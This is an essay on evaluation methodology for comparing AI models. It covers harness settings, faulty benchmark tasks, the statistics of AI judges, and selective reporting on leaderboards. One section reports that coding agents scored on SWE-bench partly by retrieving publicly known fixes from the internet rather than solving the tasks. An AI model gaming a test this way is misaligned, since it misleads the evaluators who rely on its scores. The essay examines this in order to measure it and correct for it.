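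OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that turning on the same two memory features raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn.

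OpenAI benefits from using the harness that gives the higher score. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet gives the best defence of that harness in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers general-purpose settings fair if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark. He rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less equal, but he accepts this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

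The 62.7% score is useful for comparing Astra with other models, because all of them use the same minimal interface, the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in that harness, so the improvement was very large. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays these games with memory features that OpenAI's customers can use. It is the score to use for judging whether Astra is capable of playing them well, because the 62.7% understates that ability. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows human-level general intelligence.

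Many readers saw 99.9% compared with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had made this comparison itself. To show that Astra with its own memory features beats a rival, an evaluator would have to give the rival comparable features. Such features can make a large difference. NVIDIA reports a perfect score on the public games for Claude Opus 5 inside NVIDIA's agent system, while ARC Prize had reported about 30% for Opus 5. NVIDIA warns, however, that the two results differ in too many ways to measure what its system contributed.

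### Faulty tasks

Some tasks are impossible to pass fairly. On SWE-bench Verified, the model sees the description of a bug but not the tests that grade its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that looks for a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different name fails.

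OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because faults that cause correct fixes to be rejected should be most common among the tasks OpenAI chose. If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the 500 tasks are faulty. This is more than the earlier estimate of 5–10% on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

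The audit provides little information about the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved them consistently, their tests can't be rejecting every correct fix. But the tests could be weak enough to pass a wrong fix, and an audit that selects tasks the model failed will miss most such tests.

Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI also got models from OpenAI and two other companies to reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

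OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-bench Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and only those got a detailed review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which assumes that all 445 unflagged tasks are sound.

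*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that assumption. The team, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, reviewed the whole set, repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Together these make up 66% of the set, but that figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the grading files, often to stop the grader running unrelated tests. After several rounds of audits, the team still edited the instructions of 116 more tasks in a final pass over every task, mostly to state something the tests already required. Reviewing only flagged tasks would probably have missed many of these.

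Correcting faults doesn't necessarily raise the average score. *CodeAssay* (2026), a code-generation benchmark, regraded 1,890 stored programs after an audit of its tasks. 83 programs went from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass, so 9% of the grades changed but the average barely moved.

For A and B, the effect depends on which tasks are faulty. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks are impossible to pass. Without them, A scores 77.5% and B 72.5%, and the lead grows from 4 points to 5. McNemar's test gives the same p-value because both models had failed all 100. B's developer has a much stronger case if the faults are among the 70 tasks that only A solved. If A passed 20 of those because it remembered names missing from the descriptions, removing them leaves 50 tasks that only A solved and 50 that only B solved, so A no longer leads.

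### Answers found instead of worked out

SWE-bench tasks come from bugs that programmers have already fixed in public, so an agent with internet access can sometimes find the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by the coding-software company Cursor, which used an AI model to review the records of Claude Opus 4.8 Max attempting all 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the agent's successes as cases where it had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

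The 63% overstates how much the score depended on retrieval. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14 points. So Opus could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a frontier model that had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks. After they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%).

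Cursor sells Composer and promotes CursorBench, its own benchmark built from non-public code, so it benefits when people distrust public benchmarks. But Composer had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which is unfavourable to Cursor. Some of the drop may have occurred because the stricter setup also blocked legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. The prompt also affects the amount of retrieval. Jain notes that retrieval increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

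### Does the setup affect both models equally?

Supporters of A have a good reply to many of these objections. If the setup adds s_A to A's score and s_B to B's, then

measured lead = true lead + (s_A − s_B)

A memory limit that lowers both models' scores by 5 points doesn't change the gap between them. B's developer therefore has to show that the setup lowered B's score more than A's, not just that it was flawed. This reasoning applies only to comparisons between models. When a single score is measured against a fixed threshold, such as the 60% for extra safeguards, the full 5-point error remains and can change the result.

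The test setup often affects models differently. Jain reports that on SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% in the open setup and Claude Opus 4.6 Max scored 76.3%. With restricted access, Composer fell to 71.6% while Opus slipped only to 76.1%, so Composer went from leading by almost 3 points to trailing by more than 4.

Harnesses also suit some models better than others. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness's average effect and the interaction between harness and model (how well a particular harness suits a particular model) together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The rest came from the model's average effect and differences between runs. No harness was best for every model, so using the same harness for A and B does not guarantee that s_A equals s_B.

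An evaluator can check whether the setup changes the lead by running both models in both setups. This takes many attempts. One run of each model in each setup measures the change in the lead on these 500 tasks with a margin of 3.9 points, assuming the same amount of luck as earlier for A and B. Five runs of each reduce the margin to 1.8 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four harnesses, with one run of each combination on only 15 tasks, and the differences between harnesses are about as large as the noise between runs. A critic who reruns a test in another harness and gets a different score has to meet the same standard.

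### What an evaluator can do

The first step is to match the harness version, the provider, the time and token limits, and the hardware. For containers, Anthropic recommends setting the kill limit above the reserved amount, at a level where scores under the two limits fall within noise of each other. On Terminal-Bench, a kill limit of three times the recommended amount met this test. The check requires enough runs, because in a small test almost any two limits will give scores within noise of each other. Running the evaluation on several days also helps, since Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, though it hasn't measured the effect.

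Epoch AI publishes most of what a critic would want to know about its SWE-bench Verified setup, including the prompt, tools, token limits and network rules. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its systems, and it calculates that leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points. When it upgraded the harness, environment and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it reran key models and removed older results from the default chart.

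The second step is to vary the setup on purpose to see whether the conclusions hold. In his own experiment, Seryakov asked a small Llama model how it would play a poker hand against opponents with different first names. With one male and one female name, the model appeared to be sexist. With ten names, its behaviour depended on the particular name, not the sex. When he changed the temperature, the names that made a difference changed too. The experiment covered only one model and one hand, but adding names and changing the temperature each overturned a conclusion.

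The evaluator should then report the range. If A leads B by 4 points in one harness, 1 in another and 5 in a third, readers need all three figures, each with its own confidence interval. A standard error calculated across the three would mean little, because the harnesses aren't a random sample. An evaluator who lacks the resources to vary the setup can follow Seryakov's other suggestion and claim only that A beat B in this harness, with these limits.

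Finally, the evaluator should read the transcripts, the records of what each agent did. They can reveal copied fixes and show whether a failed attempt ended in a wrong answer, a crash or a timeout. Wang and colleagues found that harnesses usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how well they scored on the questions they had in common. If 20 of B's failures were crashes, the evaluator can rerun those tasks, but must also rerun any tasks on which A crashed.

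## Can a result graded by another AI model be defended?

Suppose the 500 tasks require written answers, and the evaluator used a third AI model to decide which answers were correct. B's developer can argue that A's lead came from the grader.

A model judge receives a prompt containing the task, an answer and a marking guide, and writes a verdict such as "correct" or a score from 1 to 5. Some evaluators instead have it choose the better of two models' answers. Judges cost little to run, so evaluators use them where no program can check the answers and human grading would take too long.

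AI judges can be inconsistent, changing a verdict on a second attempt or disagreeing with each other. They can also make systematic errors. Arawjo lists known preferences for long answers, confident answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own writing. Averaging over more verdicts reduces the inconsistency but not the systematic errors.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers for harmful content and flags 100 of them (10%). Its sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless answers that it passes, is 95%. Some flags are correct and some are false alarms:

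observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, so about 59 of the 1,000 answers were harmful. The judge caught 53 of them, missed 6, and wrongly flagged 47 of the 941 harmless ones. The two kinds of mistake don't cancel because there are far more harmless answers than harmful ones.

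Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. They show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates above, the dividing line is a true rate of one third.

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the observed lead is J times the true lead, so it is smaller but still favors the same model. With a J of 0.85, a 4-point lead becomes 3.4 points.

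### What it costs to estimate the error rates

Nobody knows a judge's error rates exactly. The evaluator estimates them by having people label some answers that the judge has also graded, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Write p for the observed rate, θ for the true rate, n for the number of answers graded, q₁ and q₀ for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless answers that people labelled. The basic formula that Lee and colleagues use is

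variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/J²

The uncorrected 95% interval for the 1,000 answers is 8.1% to 11.9%, which excludes the corrected rate of 5.9%. If the error rates were known exactly, the corrected interval would be 5.9% plus or minus 2.2 points. If they were estimated from 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, it would be 5.9% plus or minus 5.2 points, or 0.7% to 11.1%.

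About 80% of that variance comes from the specificity, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to 941 harmless answers. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the human labels between the two groups, which would put about 173 of the 200 on harmless answers and reduce the margin to 4.3 points.

They tested their interval, which adds small-sample adjustments to this formula, in simulations with 1,000 judged answers, 200 human labels, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Across 21 true rates, with 10,000 repetitions of each, the corrected 95% interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives balanced.

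The evaluator might do better without the judge. If people graded a random 200 of the 1,000 answers and the evaluator used only those grades, the margin would be about 3.3 points, smaller than for either corrected result. Lee and colleagues calculate that, under this correction, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if both exceed about 85%, even when it can grade unlimited answers for free. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

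### Combining human and judge labels

The error-rate correction wastes information. It uses the human labels to learn how the judge errs, but ignores what they show about how common harmful answers are. Prediction-powered inference uses both. People grade a random sample of the answers, the judge grades all of them, and the estimate is

human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

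Suppose people find 6% of the sample harmful, while the judge flags 11% of the sample and 10% of all the answers. The judge's flags suggest that the sample contains slightly more harmful answers than the full set, so the estimate should come down a little. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 6% + 0.5 × (10% − 11%), or 5.5%. A refined version called PPI++ sets λ from the data to minimize the variance. If the judge is useless, λ will be near zero and the estimate will be close to the human average.

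The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's and the humans' grades. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combined data are worth:

effective labels = human labels/(1 − ρ² × (1 − human labels/all answers))

For the harmful-content judge, ρ² is 0.44, so 200 random human labels give about as much precision as 310 would alone. The margin of error falls from 3.3 points to 2.6. Only about 12 of the 200 answers would be harmful, so these margins are approximate, but the order is clear. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than the error-rate correction for pass/fail grades.

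The error-rate correction has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which can be biased when the labelled answers contain a different share of harmful ones from the test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works in that case, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator who wants to reuse last year's labels may therefore prefer it. But evaluators can make sure they label a random sample, as prediction-powered inference requires, whereas they can't make a judge err at the same rate on every model.

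### When the judge errs differently on different models

Suppose model A solves 62% of tasks and model B solves 58%, and the judge passes 90% of correct answers from either. It rejects 90% of A's wrong answers but only 75% of B's, because B's mistakes are more persuasive. The judge then passes 59.6% of A's answers and 62.7% of B's, so B appears to lead by 3.1 points.

If the evaluator measured the judge's error rates on A's answers and applied them to both models, the correction would give A its true 62.0% and B 65.9%, increasing B's false lead to 3.9 points. Dividing by J enlarges any error from the mismatch, and does so more when the judge is poor.

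Fiedler found a severe real case when Mistral Large judged two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
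| Error-rate correction, shared rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction gave the wrong winner with high confidence. Using separate error rates removed that false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated its lead, and its interval missed the true value. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the raw grades and the shared correction both gave the same wrong winner.

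Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and publishing the difference with a confidence interval. In biology the difference was clearly not zero, so this check would have warned the evaluator. But it can miss a problem. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the two models were 0.3 points apart. With Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

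For A and B, the evaluator should therefore have people grade both models' answers on the same random sample of tasks, and apply prediction-powered inference to the differences. The margin of error can still be wide. If people grade both models on 100 of the 500 tasks, and ρ² for the differences is 0.5, the estimate is about as precise as one from 167 tasks graded by people. The margin for A's lead is then 7.4 points, compared with 4.3 if every grade on the 500 tasks were right. With only 500 tasks, it may be better to have people grade all 1,000 answers.

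### Why high agreement is not enough

Evaluators often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people. Arawjo's paper on evalstats, his software for analysing small evaluations, gives a counterexample using 860 essays by US students learning English. Trained human raters had scored all the essays for quality, and their scores did not differ significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.47).

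Arawjo averaged the scores of six model judges from six providers. On 30 random essays per topic, their agreement with people was 0.66 (1 is perfect), which researchers conventionally call "substantial". Yet a test on the judges' scores found a difference between topics with a p-value of 0.00019. The judges had overrated one topic and slightly underrated another, and averaging their scores had not removed the pattern. After prediction-powered correction, the p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the human-labelled sample 300 times, the corrected test found a difference in 5.0% of the draws, about what chance alone should produce.

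Better agreement doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of false positives. In Arawjo's simulations of 5-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on most measures, and returned to the normal rate only above 0.99. This is probably because a precise judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one model looks significant. For pass/fail grades, higher agreement did help, but a judge with an agreement of 0.81 could still produce false positives about 37% of the time.

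To check the corrections, Arawjo simulated 2,046 situations with no true difference for each of nine statistical tests and generated 200 datasets per situation. He varied the judge's bias and noise, the number of tasks and the number of human labels. The corrected tests stayed near their intended 5% false-positive rate. He then ran the whole program 717,600 times on evaluations with 15 to 1,000 tasks and 2 to 10 systems, and coverage was close to 95% throughout. The results are strong for the situations he simulated, but most of them assume that people label a random sample and label it well.

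Arawjo advises evaluators to:

- adjust the judge's prompt on separate data, never on the answers used for the correction;
- label at least 30 answers per system, and publish no corrected statistics with fewer than 15;
- aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and drop the judge if it is below 0.2;
- correct the results however good the agreement looks.

Even at a ρ² of 0.4, with 30 human labels and 300 judged answers per system, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 human labels. A small labelled sample can also make the judge look more accurate than it is. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 answers, the software treats it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial disagreements in opposite directions and disclosing them.

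### How much depends on the choice of judge

An evaluator without human labels can still measure how much the score depends on the judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes a framework called "total evaluation error". In a pilot study, several judges grade the same answers under several wordings of the grading prompt. A mixed-effects model then splits the variation between answers, judges, prompts, their combinations and repeated calls. For N answers, M judges and V prompts, the main terms are

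variance of the score = answers/N + judges/M + prompts/V + (answers × judges)/(N × M) + (prompts × judges)/(V × M) + ...

Each name stands for the variance from that source, and a product of names stands for the variance from their interaction, such as how differently each judge treats each answer. Adding more answers reduces only the terms divided by N, and the usual standard error leaves out the other terms.

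Messing applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Four AI models each answered 36 prompts. He dropped three refusals, and three judges decided whether each of the remaining 141 responses was safe. The variance of the average safety score broke down as follows.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses | 20.8% |
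| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to prompt wording | 12.4% |

Repeated calls to the same judge accounted for less than 0.5%, so adding more would hardly help. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

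In this study and one on labelling political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. An interval that accounted for all the sources of uncertainty would therefore be 2.1 to 3.3 times as wide.

Adding tasks can make the usual interval less trustworthy. Messing had three judges grade 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches under five prompts. Intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but only 78% with 2,000, because they narrowed around that judge's own average. Coverage for the corrected intervals stayed at 95% or above. The "true" value in this test was the average over all three judges and five prompts, not the human votes. If the judges share a bias, as in the essay example, corrected intervals can contain the judges' average every time and still miss the truth.

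A critic could also attack the treatment of judges. Messing calls them fixed, meaning that the evaluator chose them deliberately, but his interval includes variance for generalising to new judges. If the claim concerns only these three judges, the interval is too wide, and he reports coverage of 99% to 100%. If the claim is about judges in general, the interval may well be too narrow, because the formula divides by three where the usual estimate for a wider population divides by two, and it uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of the 4.3 appropriate for three observations. The three judges were also hand-picked rather than randomly sampled, and a standard deviation estimated from so few is uncertain by about half.

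The result barely depends on any one judge, since the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed each judge in turn. But the 43.8% figure comes from only three judges and 36 prompts, so it can't be assumed to hold for other evaluations. Messing works under contract for MLCommons, which paid his salary for the research.

The largest component matters less when the claim is about model A's lead over model B, because strictness that affects both equally cancels out. A judge that is stricter with B than with A would change the lead, but Messing's model does not include that interaction. His framework is therefore most useful for comparing a score with a threshold, such as a maximum rate of unsafe answers. To compare two models, the evaluator needs to run Fiedler's check on each.

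Using several judges is still sensible. On Chatbot Arena, averaging 1-to-5 ratings over judges and prompts raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. The evaluator should name the judges before seeing any scores, to avoid being accused of choosing a favourable one.

### How many people should grade each answer?

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, so they can only recover the rate human graders would have reported, including their mistakes. Suppose the judge in the harmful-content example flags exactly the 59 harmful answers. The human graders also catch all 59, but wrongly mark 5% of the harmless answers, about 47, as harmful. Measured against their labels, the judge would appear to have caught only 59 of 106 harmful answers, a sensitivity of 56%. The correction would then raise the rate from the correct 5.9% to 10.6%.

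When human labels are used to correct an automated grader, the labellers' expertise matters. The research organisation RAND found that its best automated grader did at least as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, so labels from such a group would be a weak basis for correcting it.

On subjective questions, people may disagree without anyone being wrong. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. It compares two models that really differ and shows which numbers of items and raters make the difference statistically significant. They tested between 1 and 500 raters per item.

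Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. The number needed depends on what the score measures. More items help more than extra raters if the score is agreement with the majority verdict, but extra raters matter more if it measures how closely a model matches the full range of opinion. This is because two comments can both have a "not toxic" majority even if one divides people almost evenly and the other hardly at all. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are split well between items and raters.

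*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), an earlier study, found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of AI systems than rating half as many documents twice. The two findings are compatible, because the earlier study had only three ratings per document to draw on and aimed to rank systems consistently, not to describe the range of opinion. Neither finding makes ten raters a general rule. One competent person may be enough to check whether A's answer to a mathematics problem is correct, while judging whether a joke is offensive may take twenty.

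The required number of raters can also rise when the analysis accounts for individual raters' habits. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item on the toxicity data rose from 9 to 20 once the simulation allowed for separate groups of raters working on separate batches, because each group's own tendencies add variation. An evaluator who divides the grading between teams should give each team both models' answers to the same tasks, with the models' names hidden, so that a strict team lowers both models' scores alike.

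## Could the result have been picked from many?

Even if the evaluator has matched the setup, checked the grader and calculated a correct interval for A's lead, B's developer can still ask how many other results the evaluator saw before publishing this one. If it was the best of ten, its p-value is too small, though rechecking the arithmetic would reveal no mistake. A reader who sees only that result can't apply Bonferroni's or Holm's correction, because both require the number of comparisons.

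### What picking the best adds

If ten variants of A are equally good, their scores differ only by luck and follow a bell curve. The highest of K scores is below x only if all K are, which has probability Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. For ten scores, this probability is one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, so the median best score is 1.50 standard deviations above the true level. The mean is slightly higher, at 1.54, because the best score is occasionally very high.

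With the 1 point of run-to-run noise assumed earlier for A, the best of ten variants scores about 1.5 points too high on average. The gain rises slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.16 for five, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for a hundred. The amount of noise matters more. Yuan and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME across 12 hardware setups, so publishing the best of 12 such scores would add about 15 points on average.

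If A and B were equally good, a single comparison on 500 tasks would show a significant lead for A 2.5% of the time. Publishing the best of ten variants of A raises this to about 9%. For the narrower claim about these 500 tasks, it rises to about 14%.

Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead over the average variant may be real. If the true differences have variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. With both standard deviations at 1 point, the best of ten variants should score 2.2 points above the average variant, and 1.1 of those points should disappear in a fresh test. Picking the top-scoring variant is therefore a sensible way to develop a model, but the score used to pick it is a poor estimate of its quality.

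### Where the choices are

An evaluator comparing A with B has to choose:

- the prompt, including any worked examples;
- the temperature and other sampling settings;
- the judge and its instructions;
- the metric, such as success on one attempt or at least one success in five;
- which tasks to exclude because they crashed or look faulty;
- when to stop adding tasks or runs;
- which version of each model to test.

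With two reasonable options for each of seven choices, there are 2⁷, or 128, possible evaluations. Even a small change can make a result statistically significant. A's lead in the original results has a p-value of 0.07, and dropping two of the 50 tasks that only B solved lowers it to 0.04. Choosing when to stop can also produce a significant result. If two models are equally good and the evaluator tests the difference after each of five equal batches of tasks, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is 14% instead of 5%.

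Even the method for calculating the error bar is a choice. The blogger cstorm125 (2026), in *Benchmaxxing Series*, simulated eight runs of a model on 4,000 questions. Resampling the questions gave a margin of ±1.58 points. Resampling the runs, which ignores uncertainty about the choice of questions, gave ±0.81. Dividing that standard error by the square root of the number of resamples gave ±0.12. The last method is wrong because more resamples shrink the margin without adding any data. It found a difference between two identical models about 40% of the time.

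Some people search these options deliberately. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell, which retracted eighteen papers after investigators found that researchers had often sliced and reanalysed data until a result became statistically significant.

An honest evaluator can bias the p-value in the same way without running a second analysis. Suppose the evaluator expected A to win clearly, sees the p-value of 0.07 and looks through A's failures for an explanation. The evaluator finds two broken tasks and removes them. Both removals are correct, but the evaluator didn't check B's failures for broken tasks, and wouldn't have checked A's if A had won clearly. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths.

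### How often the choices change a conclusion

The largest measurement of this problem comes from social science, where researchers use language models to label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. Model judges also label texts in AI evaluations. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They labelled the texts with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, then checked whether each set of labels led to the same conclusion as human labels.

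Messing cites this study's findings that 31% of hypotheses tested with the best models gave wrong conclusions and that a malicious researcher could reverse 68% of significant effects. Both figures are in the paper, but they measure different things.

The 31% applies to an ordinary researcher who picks one reasonable configuration without searching. It is the average of two error rates, not the share of all hypotheses that came out wrong. For GPT-4o, the model with the lowest risk, 26.3% of hypotheses with no real difference came out significant. Of those with a real difference, 36% came out wrong, with 31.7% non-significant and 4.3% significant in the wrong direction. The average of 26.3% and 36% is about 31%.

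The 68% figure applies to a researcher who can choose from all 18 models and their prompts, including models with only a billion parameters that a reviewer might reject. For 68.3% of real effects, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. A researcher could manufacture an effect the same way in 94.4% of cases where there was none. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, a researcher could still manufacture an effect in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

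A researcher using GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt would find a nonexistent effect about a quarter of the time, while one free to choose among seven good models could find one more than two thirds of the time.

The error rates are partly an artefact of the significance threshold. The study counted a wrong conclusion if human labels gave a p-value of 0.049 and model labels gave 0.051. Errors were most common near 0.05 but remained frequent further away. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may make fewer labelling errors, but the study found that even accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions.

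### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Developers can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under anonymous labels, so a developer could test many variants, see their scores and release the best one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and identified ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, the latter shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Pre-release testing was common. LMArena, which runs the site, counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models in its post *Celebrating Community Impact*.

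Singh and colleagues are less clear about how much this raises a score. In their summary, they say that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in the main text they say that 20 variants add about 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, those gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so the two figures can't come from the same simulation.

They also ran a test on the real leaderboard, submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

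The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and had nothing to do with the real leaderboard. They estimate that a developer gains about 11 points after testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. They also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the 17-point gap was noise. That is true, but a developer exploits such noise by testing many variants.

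The operators have the better case on the size of the gain from luck. Messing separately projects a gain of 10 points from testing 27 variants at 3,464 votes each, the median number of votes when a model joins the leaderboard. Both estimates imply noise of about 5 points per variant, while the 100-point figure would require thirteen times as much.

The operators' other defence is weaker. They said that publishing only the released model's score prevents developers from reporting their highest test score. The blogger Willison was disappointed with this reply. The developer chooses which model to release after seeing the scores, so the rule doesn't prevent selection.

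New votes remove luck, but they don't change what the developer selected for. A variant that wins because Arena's voters like its style will keep winning, whether or not it is better at other work. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as saying it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models match the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable if the claim is about those preferences, but misleading if readers take the score as evidence about a different model. In April 2025 the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly available version to the site.

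The operators have since changed the rules. They first promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, any released model that was tested anonymously carries a similar mark until it has "enough fresh votes", but the policy gives no number. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it begins, and the operators publish its score. But developers may still test several private variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test ends. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score, including private ones, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

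### How much a better grading design helps

The expected gain from picking the best variant is the multiplier for the number of variants times the standard deviation of the noise. An evaluator who can't control how many variants a developer tries can still reduce the gain by reducing the noise. Messing resampled his 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches to estimate the gain for a developer who tests 27 equally good variants and reports the highest score. The table shows the expected gain in rating points, along with his projection for 3,464 votes per model.

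| Who grades the answers | Gain on the 4,676 matches | Projected gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One model judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three model judges, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

The 43% reduction that Messing reports, from 56 points to 32, is relative to a single model judge, which Chatbot Arena doesn't use for its ranking. Relative to human voters, the reduction is about 30%.

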